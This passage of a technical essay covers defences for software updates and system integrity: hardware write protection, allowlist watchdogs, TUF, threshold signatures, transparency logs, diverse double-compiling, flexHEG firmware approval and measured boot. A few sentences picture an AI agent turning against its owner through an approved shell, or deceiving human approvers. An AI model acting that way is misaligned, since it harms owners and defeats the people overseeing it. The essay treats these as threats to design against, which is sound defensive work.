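The computer is unusable while the updater runs. Switching to the updater and back took 2 to 4 seconds, and saving 50 photos totalling 85.6 megabytes took about 23 seconds. Large files transferred faster, at about 32 megabytes per second for reads and 42 for writes. At those speeds, copying a 1-gigabyte system update would take about a minute, which a laptop's owner could easily accept once a month. The prototype ran on Windows and Linux and added 5,190 lines of trusted code to an existing tool that handles the switching.

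Inuksuk depends on the drive's firmware, which isn't always trustworthy. Zhao and Mannan cite research showing that two Crucial models accepted undocumented commands through which privileged software could install unsigned firmware. An attacker could then remove the write protection. A component on the storage path can also attack the computer directly. *Pandora’s Box in Your SSD* (Wertenbroek and Dassatti, 2024) describes a malicious drive with hacking tools in its firmware, built to challenge the assumption that storage hardware is trustworthy. A gatekeeper on that path must therefore be highly trustworthy, and the filter on direct memory access should limit what it can reach.

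### The executable watchdog

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose a more ambitious gatekeeper, the *executable watchdog*. It sits on the data connection between the main processor and a drive reserved for programs, scripts and configuration files. The main processor can't directly access the files, folders or file system on this drive and must send every request to the watchdog.

The watchdog computes the hash of each file and looks it up in an *allowlist*, a list of known software that may run. It keeps the list locally and checks it against a server. If the hash is not on the list, the watchdog refuses to store the file. It also interrupts transfers that would load unknown code from the drive into memory. An allowlist blocks new malware because the malware's hash is not on it, whereas ordinary antivirus software tries to recognise malware and can miss kinds that nobody has seen before.

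Updates bypass the main processor. The watchdog regularly checks servers for newer versions, then fetches and installs them, and it can remove a program that turns out to be malicious. A compromised operating system therefore can't withhold a patch by falsely reporting that the network is down. However, the watchdog needs its own network software, which gives attackers another way to reach it.

The executable watchdog is only a proposal. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy report no prototype, measurements or attack tests, and they cite their detailed paper on it as unpublished. Wittkotter has since described starting an open-source developer community called NoGoStar, but it does not appear to have produced a working watchdog. The rootkit-resistant disk is evidence that one part of the idea, refusing writes in hardware, works with little overhead, but nobody has shown the same for the other parts.

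Several details would have to be settled before anyone could build this design. An operating system usually loads a program in pieces as it needs them, but a file's hash covers the whole file. The watchdog could read the entire file first, which is slow, or store a hash for every block and combine these hashes in a tree, to verify one block without reading the others. Android and ChromeOS already check their system partitions with such trees, although the kernel does the checking. Configuration files are harder still because each machine has its own settings, so no publisher can supply their hashes in advance. The same is true of programs that a company writes for itself.

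The watchdog also inspects only what passes through its own wires, so it misses code that arrives over the network, which can go straight into memory. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assign that problem to other watchdogs, including one that freezes the processor for a millisecond at unannounced moments and searches its cache and memory for altered programs. This search would miss malicious code that runs and erases itself between two searches.

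### Reconstructing files from blocks

A gatekeeper could leave the file system to the operating system and work out which file is changing from the blocks being written. Such a device could plug into any computer without special drivers. In *The Reverse File System*, Guardiola Múzquiz, González-Gómez and Soriano-Salvador describe a device they built this way for a simpler purpose, protecting logs. The device, Socarrat, is a small single-board computer that looks to the host like an ordinary USB disk. The host can add to the log file on it, but Socarrat discards any attempt, even by an administrator, to change or delete earlier entries.

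Operating systems keep recent changes in memory and write the blocks out of order, so a file's recorded size may grow before its new contents arrive. Socarrat therefore waits until the writes have paused for 10 milliseconds, waits another second, and then copies the new entries to its private log. This worked in every test, but Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no strong guarantee. If the contents arrived even later, the device would record zeroes. They get a firm guarantee by having the host write all data to a journal first, which makes the device much slower. Without this journaling, speeds ranged from about 4 megabytes per second on the weakest boards to more than 63 on the best.

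Programs would be harder for the device to track than logs, because a log only grows at the end, while an installer may write a program's blocks in any order. The device can't compute the program's hash until the last block arrives, so until then it would have to keep the unfinished file where the operating system can't run it. Socarrat already needs about 8,400 lines of code to interpret two file systems. At the typical bug rate that Nasahl and colleagues cite, that code would contain between 8 and 210 bugs, and it reads an attacker's input. Giving the gatekeeper a complete signed image, or letting it run the file system itself, looks safer than having it work out files from block writes.

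### Controlling which memory may run

Even a perfect check on the storage path misses code that an attacker assembles in memory. A hypervisor can catch such code because it controls the memory that the operating system uses. This method is usually called hypervisor-enforced code integrity.

Processors divide memory into *pages*, usually of 4 kilobytes. The kernel keeps a table that states whether software may read, write or execute each page, and an attacker who controls the kernel can edit that table. The hypervisor keeps a second table out of the kernel's reach. The processor permits an action only if both tables do:

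*allowed(page, action) = kernel's table(page, action) and hypervisor's table(page, action)*

The hypervisor ensures no page is ever both writable and executable. When the kernel wants to load a new driver, it copies the driver into writable pages and asks the hypervisor to approve them. The hypervisor first withdraws write permission, then checks the driver's signature, and only then allows the pages to run. If it checked the signature before withdrawing write permission, the kernel could replace the code after the check. To change an approved page later, the kernel must give up permission to run it and go through the check again.

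The second table refers to physical memory, so the kernel can't get around the rule by giving one page two addresses, one for writing and one for running. The hypervisor also has to control the filter on direct memory access, so that no device can overwrite an approved page.

Windows offers this protection for kernel code as "memory integrity". Nemati's monitor works similarly, using a small hypervisor to block code injection into Linux. Extending the rule to every application is harder because, like Guillotine's lock on executable memory, it would stop web browsers from generating machine code as they run. A designer can exempt such programs, which gives attackers somewhere to put their code, or make them run without generating machine code, which slows them down.

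### What approved code can still do

Both controls restrict which code may run, but not what that code does. A script can get around them because the processor treats it as data, which an approved program called an interpreter reads and carries out. Virus Bulletin's *The dark side of whitelisting* (2007) gives the example of JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. A browser runs JavaScript text as a program, while a text editor handles the same text as data.

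Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want the watchdog to hash scripts too, which helps with scripts stored in files but not when a script comes from a web page or a keyboard. An AI agent that administers a server mostly types commands into a shell, an approved interpreter that comes with the operating system. If the agent turned against its owner, it could delete data or copy secrets without running a new executable. Owners can remove interpreters from machines that don't need them, but a general-purpose server without a shell would be hard to run.

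Attackers can also recombine code that is already in memory. When a program calls a function, it stores the address the processor should return to afterwards. A bug may let an attacker overwrite a series of these addresses, so that the processor jumps to a few instructions in one function, then a few in another, and so on. A large program contains enough such fragments to perform almost any task. Every page involved is unchanged and has a valid signature. Some processors keep a second, protected copy of the return addresses and stop the program if the two copies differ. This does not stop attacks that alter only data, such as the value recording whether a user is an administrator.

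As one safeguard, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy give the executable watchdog separate memories for instructions and data, so that a file under inspection can never become part of its program. An attacker who finds a bug in the watchdog might still be able to recombine the instructions it already has.

Suppose an attacker emails a malicious document to someone whose document reader is on the allowlist but has an unknown flaw. The table shows how the attack proceeds on a machine with a gatekeeper for system files and a hypervisor that checks kernel code.

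| Attacker's step | Gatekeeper on storage | Hypervisor check |
|---|---|---|
| The reader opens the document, and the flaw lets the attacker take control of it | No effect, because the document is data | No effect, because the reader is not kernel code |
| The attacker exploits a kernel flaw by changing data or recombining code | No effect | No effect |
| The attacker loads new code into the kernel | No effect if the code stays in memory | Blocks it |
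| The attacker replaces a system program on disk | Blocks it | No effect on the disk |
| The computer restarts, and the reader reopens the same document | System programs are intact, but the attack begins again | The same |

The allowlist did not stop the first intrusion, because the attacker used software that was already on the list. It did prevent the attacker from installing anything among the system files, just as the rootkit-resistant disk stopped Mood-NT from surviving a restart.

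Protected storage makes a compromised machine much easier to repair. Instead of erasing everything, the owner can restart into a sound system, install a patch for the flaw and be rid of that malware. But Butler and colleagues acknowledge that files users may change, such as their lists of scheduled tasks, can reinfect the system after each restart until someone fixes the flaw (last row of the table). Protected storage also does little for a server that never restarts, because the attacker can stay in memory.

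### Asking a person

The rootkit-resistant disk leaves the final decision to a person with a token. On most computers, a person decides by clicking "Allow" in a window, which gives no protection once an attacker controls the operating system. The attacker can fake the click, display a prompt for a routine security update while asking the security processor to install something else, or report that an update succeeded when nothing happened.

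A person's approval can be trusted only if both the answer and the information it is based on bypass the main processor. The security processor therefore needs its own display and button, or exclusive control of the shared ones while it requests approval. It should show the publisher and version from its own verified copy of the update, and ignore any description supplied by the operating system. Pressing the button then approves only that copy. This is more precise than the token on the rootkit-resistant disk, which shows that somebody intends to change the system but doesn't specify the change.

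Inuksuk uses the computer's ordinary screen and keyboard while the operating system is suspended. To delete protected files, the user has to select them in a simple file browser inside the updater, so malware can't choose the files in advance. Malware might still imitate the updater and falsely report that everything was saved. Zhao and Mannan therefore let the user pick a secret phrase or picture, which only the genuine updater can display. This works if the user notices when the phrase or picture is missing, which people in a hurry can easily fail to do.

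A separate approval device is easier to tell apart from the computer. Barisani's *Armored Witness* describes Armory Drive, an encrypted USB drive that the owner unlocks from a phone over Bluetooth. The drive's security does not depend on the computer it is plugged into. A similar device could request approval for updates through the phone, and an attacker would have to compromise both the phone and the computer to fake an approval. The screen must also be trustworthy. Schneier's *Hacking a Phone Through a Replacement Touchscreen* reports that researchers hid malware in replacement screens for a phone and a tablet. The screens could record what the user typed and install malicious apps.

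A trusted display reliably shows users what they are approving, but not whether they should approve it. The main processor still controls everything else they see. It can send an email that appears to come from the IT department, or show a warning that the disk will fail unless the user approves a repair. Zhao and Mannan describe ransomware that encrypts files but decrypts each one when the user opens it. Because the files look fine on the untrusted screen, the user deletes the old versions on the trusted one to save space, and destroys the last good copies. An AI that has read the company's correspondence could be much more convincing than a fake warning.

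Repetition also wears people down. Suppose someone examines each request carefully and wrongly approves a malicious one only 1% of the time. If an attacker can make *n* attempts, and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

With 12 attempts, that is about 11%. With 100, it is about 63%, and real people become less careful as they receive more requests. The security processor should therefore limit how often it asks and reject anything with an invalid signature without asking.

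### Taking people out

Wittkotter goes further and argues that people should have no part in low-level security. Attackers can deceive, blackmail or recruit them, and an attack by a capable AI could be over before anyone reacts. On this view, hardware should accept or reject code automatically, and no one should hold a secret that could unlock it.

Automatic checking is right for routine updates. A machine can compare signatures and version numbers more reliably than an administrator, whose attention declines over many requests. Asking people to confirm every patch would mainly teach them to approve patches without checking, and it would delay urgent ones.

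People still have to write the automatic rules. Someone decides which software belongs on the list, and if the list contains a malicious program, automation delivers it to every machine at once. Wittkotter's proposal has the same weakness. Asked how anyone could trust such security components if an AI had already infiltrated the developers' computers, Wittkotter answers that trust can come only from constantly scrutinizing the source code and development tools, and hopes that open source will win over experts. But an attacker could try to deceive or bribe those experts.

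Designers can at least choose when to require a human decision. An automatic check should handle updates from publishers the owner has already accepted. Adding a publisher or changing the rules happens rarely enough to justify requiring a trusted display, a second person and a delay of a day or two, during which either person can consult someone who has no connection to the machine. The delay prevents an attacker from rushing the decision, and it does little harm because urgent patches come from publishers already on the list.

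## Deciding which updates and which publishers to believe

A security processor can refuse every file that lacks a valid signature, but a signature proves only that somebody signed the file with the publisher's private key. It doesn't show who used the key, whether anyone examined the file first, or whether the publisher has since released a newer version.

In August 2008, an attacker broke into a computer that the Linux publisher Red Hat used for signing software, and signed several malicious versions of the remote-login program OpenSSH. Red Hat believed that the key was safe, because extracting it from its custom hardware required physical access. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, still count such a case as a key compromise, because a customer's machine can't tell whether a file was signed by an intruder on the signing computer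 or by someone who stole the key. Red Hat also had no secure way to make customers' machines stop trusting the malicious packages. Attackers entered the signing server of Fedora, a related project, at about the same time. Fedora then sent a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the attackers might have had.

### Dividing a publisher's authority

The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification that grew out of this work. Its developers began in late 2009, after two of them had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides a publisher's authority among four roles, each of which has its own keys and signs its own file of metadata describing the updates.

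- The *root* role lists the valid keys for every role, including itself, and how many of them must sign. Each device comes with a copy of this list.
- The *targets* role lists the hash and size of every update file.
- The *snapshot* role lists the current version of each targets file. A large project has many, because the targets role can delegate parts of its job to other developers.
- The *timestamp* role signs the hash of the latest snapshot file at frequent intervals, with a short expiry date.

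A device looking for updates works through the roles in order:

1. It notes the time and looks for a newer root file. It accepts one only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it.
2. It fetches the timestamp file and checks the signatures, the expiry date and the version number, which must not be lower than the last one it accepted.
3. It fetches the snapshot file, compares its hash with the one in the timestamp file, and makes the same checks. No targets file may have gone back to an earlier version or disappeared from the list.
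4. It checks the targets file against the snapshot file in the same way.
5. It downloads the update, stops if the file exceeds the listed size, and compares the hash.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Key theft | Signs a malicious update with a stolen key | The rule that several keys must sign, and a new root file that drops the stolen key |
| Rollback | Offers an old release whose signature is still valid | The version numbers that the device has stored |
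| Freeze | Keeps repeating an old answer, so that the device sees no new updates | The expiry dates, above all the one in the timestamp file |
| Mix-and-match | Combines files that the publisher never released together | The snapshot file |

The damage a thief can do depends on which roles' keys are stolen. Samuel and colleagues found that someone with only the timestamp key can keep devices from seeing new updates until other metadata expires, but can't install anything. To install malware, a thief needs enough keys from each of the timestamp, snapshot and targets roles, or enough root keys. A publisher can therefore keep the root and targets keys offline and leave only the timestamp key, which must sign frequently, on a networked server. If attackers obtain enough root keys, the specification advises the publisher to assume that the affected machines are already compromised. Uptane, a standard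 for vehicles, uses the same four roles.

### What the security processor must check and remember

TUF is designed for a device that follows the update steps correctly while an attacker controls the network or the download servers. If the main processor is compromised, the security processor therefore has to carry out every check itself. The main processor must also be unable to change the root file, the last accepted version numbers or the time that these checks use.

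TUF requires the device to save each metadata file it accepts. If the main processor can write to that storage, it can restore last year's metadata and then offer last year's update, which will pass the rollback check. The security processor should therefore keep the version numbers in its own internal memory. That memory should be rewritable, because the timestamp version may rise every day and would use up a 32-step fuse counter in about a month.

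An expiry date gives no protection if the attacker can set the clock. Samuel and colleagues warn that anyone who can change a system's time may be able to freeze it on an old version. The security processor can have its own clock with a battery, or it can ask for the time through the main processor without trusting it. It picks a random number, starts a counter and has the main processor forward the number to a time server. The server signs the number together with the time, *T*. If the reply arrives *d* seconds after the request, then

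*T ≤ current time ≤ T + d.*

The main processor can't reuse an old reply, because the random number would be wrong. It can delay the reply, which makes the answer less precise, so the security processor should reject replies that take more than a few seconds. If no valid reply arrives for days, the security processor should report that updates are overdue.

TUF has the device check every expiry date against the time the update began, so that a file can't expire halfway through. A compromised main processor could exploit this by starting an update, waiting a month and then handing over metadata that has expired in the meantime. A time limit on the whole process prevents this.

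The full TUF specification may be too much for a small checker. When Samuel and colleagues tried TUF on the main public collection of Python software, which then had over 8,000 libraries, the snapshot file was about 1.5 megabytes. A security processor that handles firmware from one publisher can omit delegation. TUF also lets designers choose the file format, so they can use fixed-length fields, which take little code to read.

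### How much a threshold helps

Threshold signing accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* independent keys have signed it. Suppose there are five keys, and attackers compromise each one independently with probability 0.1. The chance that they get at least three is

*10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,*

compared with 0.1 for a single key. A stricter rule is safer against theft but makes it easier for the publisher to get stuck. The last column of the table assumes that each key holder is also unavailable with probability 0.1, perhaps because of illness or a lost key.

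| Rule | Attackers can approve an update | The publisher can't approve one |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Any one of five | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| Three of five | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| All five | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

These figures depend heavily on independence. If all five people sign whatever comes out of one build system, the set of computers that compiles the source code, then an attacker who controls that system needs no keys at all. Let *q* be the probability of such a shared failure. The three-of-five rule then fails with probability

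*q + (1 − q) × 0.0086.*

If *q* is 0.05, the result is about 0.058, nearly seven times as high as before. Even with a hundred signers, the result could not fall below 0.05.

An AI system that administers all the signers' computers, or that writes the review each signer reads before approving, is also a shared point of failure. Similarly, Samuel and colleagues note that small organisations tend to store many keys together, which gives them only the security of one key. They also recommend using different types of keys, generated with different software, in case one method turns out to be weak. For an update that could affect many machines, the signers should work for different organisations, each compile the program themselves, and not rely on the same AI to judge it.

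### Making every release public

An attacker with enough keys can still send a malicious update to one victim and the genuine one to everyone else. A transparency log makes this hard to hide, because it is a public, append-only record of releases and devices reject any update that is not in it.

The log combines the hashes of all releases in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole list. The log's operator signs this top hash. The operator can show that one release is among a million by sending about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, from which the device can recalculate the top hash. The operator can also prove that today's list contains all of yesterday's in the same order, so outsiders would notice if an entry disappeared.

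A dishonest operator could keep two lists and show the victim the false one. Independent *witnesses* guard against this. Each witness stores the last top hash it received and signs a new one only if the new list extends the old one. A device that requires signatures from several witnesses will not accept a private list unless enough of them collude. The Armored Witness that Barisani describes is a small computer built only to act as a witness. *Fortress* (2026), a design for logs of users' public keys, instead relies on connections between people who know each other to detect a forked list.

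Logging a release does not show that it is safe. The log helps only if somebody reads it. The publisher has the best reason to do so, because an entry it never made reveals that its key was stolen. Devices should therefore wait some hours after a release enters the log before installing it, so that the publisher has time to notice a false entry.

### Permission for one device at a time

Apple uses a different method for iPhones and other devices. Before installing a system version, a device sends Apple's server the hashes of the software, the chip's unique identification number and a fresh random number. If Apple still permits that version, the server signs a reply valid only for that chip and that request. Apple can stop devices from rolling back to a flawed version by no longer approving it, and a saved approval won't work later because the random number will be different.

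The drawback is that every installation needs Apple's server and Apple's consent. An owner can't return to an older version that Apple has stopped signing, even for a good reason. Because Apple approves installations for single devices, it could also approve a special version for one person. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to create such a version for one locked iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI got into the phone another way. If the device also required each version to appear in a public log, the public could at least see that such a version existed.

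### Checking that the program matches its source code

Reviewers read source code, but devices run the compiled program. A *reproducible build* lets others check that the program came from that source. The publisher removes everything that varies between builds, such as dates and folder names, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Several organisations can then compile the program separately and sign the hash they get. If an update needs matching signatures from three of five organisations, an attacker has to corrupt three build systems.

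The compiler itself may be malicious. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such a compiler in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password, and when it compiles a new version of the compiler, it inserts the code that does both. The programmer can then delete the malicious lines from the source code, but every later compiler built with the altered one will still contain the malicious code, and nobody will find it by reading the source. Reproducible builds don't help if all the builders use the same altered compiler, because they will all get the same malicious file.

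David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler with a different origin. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *S* its source code and *T* the second compiler.

1. Compile *S* with *T*. The result, *B*, should behave like *A*, although the files differ because different compilers made them.
2. Compile *S* again, this time with *B*. Call the result *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

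If *A* has not been tampered with and was originally compiled from *S* with itself, *C* and *A* are identical. If *A* contains Thompson's tricks, *C* and *A* differ, because the tricks are not in *S* and *T* did not add them. *T* may be slow or have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same tricks. Wheeler showed that the method works on GCC, a large, widely used compiler.

This largely answers Thompson's argument, because an attacker now has to corrupt every compiler that a tester might choose. But a match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read the source, and the computers that run the test must be sound.

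### Which checks would have stopped real attacks

In an attack that became public in December 2020, hackers placed malware on the server that SolarWinds used to build Orion, its network management program. When a compilation started, the malware swapped in an altered source file, then put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A separate build from the reviewed source would have exposed the attack by producing a different file, but more signatures on the same file would not have helped.

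The XZ backdoor of 2024 came from a trusted developer. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz, a compression program found in most Linux systems, for about two years and had become one of its maintainers. A build script that was in the official release archive but not in the public source code extracted malicious code from what looked like test files. That code gave the attacker a way into computers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating logins that took half a second too long.

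Independent builders who started from the release archive would all have reproduced this backdoor. They needed to start from the public source code instead, or compare it with the archive. Release archives often contain generated files that the source code lacks, which made the comparison harder. A rule requiring a second maintainer to approve each release might have helped if that person had examined it.

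Most of the recent attacks were simpler:

- Attackers altered the update files of the backup program AOMEI Backupper for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign*, also reports several such periods. Metadata signed with offline keys would have exposed the altered files. A device that waited a day and then fetched the update again would probably have missed the malware altogether.
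- In 2025, attackers who had broken into the hosting provider of the text editor Notepad++ redirected some users' update requests. Older versions of its updater didn't check downloads strictly enough, so a strict signature check would have stopped the attack.
- An attacker pushed a malicious update for the security program cPGuard to nearly 3,000 servers, as Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports. The attacker had compromised the update infrastructure, which would not have been enough if the servers had required signatures from keys stored elsewhere.
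- Attackers published malicious versions of Jscrambler's software with a stolen publishing credential, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). A required signature from a second person would have blocked them.
- Attackers abused Ethersphere's own release process to publish programs that stole keys to cryptocurrency wallets, as described in The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026). An independent build would have differed, unless they had changed the public source code too.

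The Jscrambler case also weakens the assumption behind the threshold arithmetic. The malware was designed to steal developers' secrets, so one stolen credential could lead to the next.

Attackers used one of the regional update servers for eScan, an antivirus program, to distribute malware for about two hours on 20 January 2026. Accounts disagree about whether the malware had a valid signature. The Hacker News' *eScan Antivirus Update Servers Compromised to Deliver Multi-Stage Malware* (2026) cites the security company Kaspersky, which found that the signature on the malicious file was fake and invalid. Infosecurity Magazine's *eScan Antivirus Supply Chain Breach Delivers Signed Malware* (2026) reports that the attackers allegedly used a compromised eScan certificate. If Kaspersky is right, an ordinary signature check would have been enough to reject the file. Otherwise, the devices needed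 a threshold or a log.

The eScan malware also changed settings on infected computers to block further updates, so the company's repair couldn't reach them automatically. A security processor with its own clock would have detected that the timestamp file had expired.

### A registry of approved hashes

The executable watchdog that Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose would look up each file's hash in a registry on a server. The watchdog has to verify that the answers come from the registry, so the design includes *key-safes*, hardware units that store keys and do all the encryption and decryption. No key, not even a public one, may appear in readable form on the main processor. Devices refer to a key by its hash and get the key, in encrypted form, from a protected directory.

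Hiding private keys is sound practice, but hiding public keys adds much less, because a public key needs protection only against replacement. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want public keys hidden so that software imitating a key-safe, lacking those keys, could not take part in an exchange. A private key locked inside each genuine unit would serve the same purpose. Hiding public keys also has serious drawbacks. Independent researchers could no longer verify the registry's signatures, and the scheme would not work with today's encrypted web connections.

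A more useful part of the proposal would give each service many equivalent keys and each device only a few of them. If a device used a key that it had never received, the service would detect that someone had compromised a key-safe.

The registry's operator decides which programs may run on every participating machine, and anyone who hacks, bribes or legally compels the operator gains the same power. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also want a global repository to certify software written by a superintelligent AI before it may run, which gives the certifiers that power too. The manufacturers that put keys into the key-safes are another central target. The operator could also learn which programs people use, although storing hashes on the device reduces the number of requests to the registry.

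Publishing the registry as a transparency log would let outsiders see what the operator approves. Owners could also require several registries to agree, and add hashes for their own programs through a trusted display. Without such changes, the registry's operator could endanger everyone, a risk previously divided among many publishers who could each endanger only their own customers.

### Several parties approving firmware for AI chips

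The same problem is more severe for governments that distrust each other. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) is a proposal to build a secure processor into AI chips that would enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, suggests that several parties jointly approve the processor's firmware and that a clock protected against tampering supply the time.

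*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for this. It computes the firmware's hash, goes through the signatures, skips unknown signers and anyone it has already counted, and accepts the firmware once *k* signatures are valid. But the program counts signers by name, so a party whose key is listed under two names would have two votes. TUF avoids this by deriving each key's identifier from the key itself.

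Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for replacing all the firmware than for changing a setting within a fixed range. An update could also change who has a vote. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) wants the same flexibility, so that an agreement could begin with one or a few countries and admit others later. The rule for changing the voting rules is therefore the most important one to protect, because if three of five parties can rewrite the list of signers, they can remove the other two.

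To stop an operator from ignoring new rules, the chip would need a new licence periodically, each stating the lowest firmware version allowed. If licences last three months, an operator can delay an update for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce this delay but create more work. Licences could arrive over a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that no secrets can leave. The same method would work on an ordinary computer whose main processor withholds patches, but whoever issues the licences could switch the computer off.

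Dalrymple also wants updates that permanently prohibit certain future rules, so that governments can make promises they can't later break. Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could repair a security flaw in a guaranteed fallback version without the users' cooperation.

Rival governments are probably more independent of each other than five employees of one company, so a threshold suits them well. They would still need to compile the firmware separately, because otherwise they would all be approving the work of whichever laboratory built it.

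### Waiting or installing at once

All these checks take time, and AI has made delay more dangerous. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November 2026 release addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier. Attackers may begin exploiting some flaws within days of their disclosure. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, cites Google's finding that attackers use language models to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it repairs. Releasing a patch therefore puts everyone who has not installed it in more danger.

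Hurried patches cause harm too. In the clearest case in an Associated Press report, the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to patching that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and others had failures in the same week, but nobody has shown that rushed security patches caused all of them. Justin Cappos, one of TUF's original designers, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. If he is right, the pressure to install imperfect patches will continue.

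A simple model helps to decide how long to wait. Let *λ* be the daily chance that someone exploits the flaw before the owner installs the patch, *b* the chance that the patch is malicious or faulty, and *τ* the average number of days until someone notices a bad patch. If both kinds of failure are equally harmful, the risk of waiting *t* days is roughly

*λt + b × e^(−t/τ),*

which is lowest at *t = τ × ln(b / λτ)*, or at zero if that number is negative.

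Suppose 1% of patches are bad and someone notices after a day on average. If the daily risk of attack is 0.1%, the best delay before installing is about 2.3 days. If attackers are already using the flaw and the risk is 2% a day, the owner should install the patch immediately. Waiting helps little against a well-hidden backdoor. The altered Orion software circulated for about nine months before anyone noticed, and no owner can leave known flaws open for that long. A delay works against crude attacks like the one on AOMEI, but only if someone installs the update first, so a company with many machines should update a few unimportant ones before the rest.

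The security processor can delay updates by a day or two by default and let the publisher shorten the delay in an emergency. An attacker will label every malicious update as urgent, so the shorter delay should require more signatures than usual, such as four of five. If flexHEG rules changed every ten minutes, as Dalrymple suggests they might, people would have no time to examine the changes. Automatic signers could meet that deadline, but they might all share the same flaw. Updates that fast should only change settings within a range that the parties have approved in advance, and new code should go through the slower process.

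## Reporting a machine's state to an outside verifier

The checks described so far take place inside the machine, but people elsewhere often need to know the results. A hospital may want to send patient records only to laptops that run its approved operating system. It can't just ask the operating system, because a compromised one can give any answer the attacker chooses. Attestation instead gives the hospital evidence of the laptop's hardware and software, signed by a component that the operating system can't alter.

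Outsiders can withhold something a machine needs until it passes an inspection. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), in which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give engineers a common vocabulary for the subject, describes a bank that refuses to deal with machines in an unknown state and a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after a device passes inspection. Malware can still run on a machine that fails the inspection, and it can stop the machine from sending any evidence, but the machine doesn't get the key in either case.

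### Recording each stage of start-up

The evidence usually begins with measured boot, in which each stage of start-up records a hash of the next stage before running it. On a PC, the record sits in a register of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the kind of security chip that guards the disk password in Inuksuk. Software can't write a value of its own choice into this register. It can only submit a measurement, *m*, and the chip then computes

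*new value = H(old value ‖ m),*

where ‖ means that the two numbers are joined end to end.

A reader can follow this by hand with a toy hash function that puts two two-digit numbers side by side, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. In this example, the firmware's measurement is 41, the boot loader's is 27 and the kernel's is 63.

1. Switching on the machine sets the register to 00.
2. Read-only code measures the firmware. Dividing 0041 by 97 leaves 41.
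3. The firmware measures the boot loader. Dividing 4127 by 97 leaves 53.
4. The boot loader measures the kernel. Dividing 5363 by 97 leaves 28.

A sound machine therefore always ends at 28. If an attacker alters the boot loader so that its measurement becomes 80, step 3 gives 09 and step 4 gives 90. The altered boot loader can't remove its own entry, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. It could try to get back to 28 by submitting a false measurement for the kernel. This is easy with the toy function, because a measurement of 01 makes 0901, which leaves 28. But nobody has a practical way to find such a number for a real hash function. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then measures the boot loader again.

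A verifier can't tell from the final value which stage changed, so the machine also keeps a list of the separate measurements. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the list and compare the result with the register. The list can stay in ordinary memory, because if an attacker edits it, the result will no longer match the register.

Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM relies on another component to collect and supply measurements. An attacker who can rewrite the code that runs first can therefore submit the expected measurements while starting different software. To prevent this, measured boot, like verified boot, must start with code that can't be changed.

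### Signing the report

The TPM holds a private key that never leaves the chip, and its manufacturer supplies a certificate for the matching public key. To obtain a report, the verifier sends a fresh random number, *n*. The main processor passes it to the TPM, which reads the register, *r*, and computes

*s = Sign(private key, H(n ‖ r)).*

The verifier accepts the report only if

*Verify(public key, H(n ‖ r), s) = true and r is on the list of approved values.*

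A compromised main processor can relay these messages but can't change them. It also can't reuse an old report, because that report contains a different random number. But the random number shows only that the chip signed the report after the challenge arrived, and the measurements in it may date from a start-up months earlier.

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among three roles. The *attester* is the machine that produces the evidence. The *verifier* compares the evidence with known good values, which usually come from the software's publisher, and signs a result. The *relying party* uses the result to decide whether to give the machine what it asked for. In the hospital, these are the laptop, a security server and the server that stores the records.

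The laptop can get a signed result from the verifier and show it to several relying parties. Birkholz and colleagues compare this result to a passport. Or the laptop can send its evidence to the records server, which forwards the evidence to the verifier and waits for an answer, as an employer does with a background check. Reusing a signed result saves work, but the result describes the laptop as it was when the verifier issued it. If the laptop may be under attack, the result should expire within minutes or hours.

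### A different key for every version

DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, is an industry standard that suits chips too small or cheap for a TPM. It makes the machine's keys depend on the measurements. Each chip contains its own random secret, *S*. At every start, read-only code measures the first layer of software, *L₁*, and derives a secret for it. That layer then does the same for the next one:

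- *k₁ = F(S, H(L₁))*
- *k₂ = F(k₁, H(L₂))*

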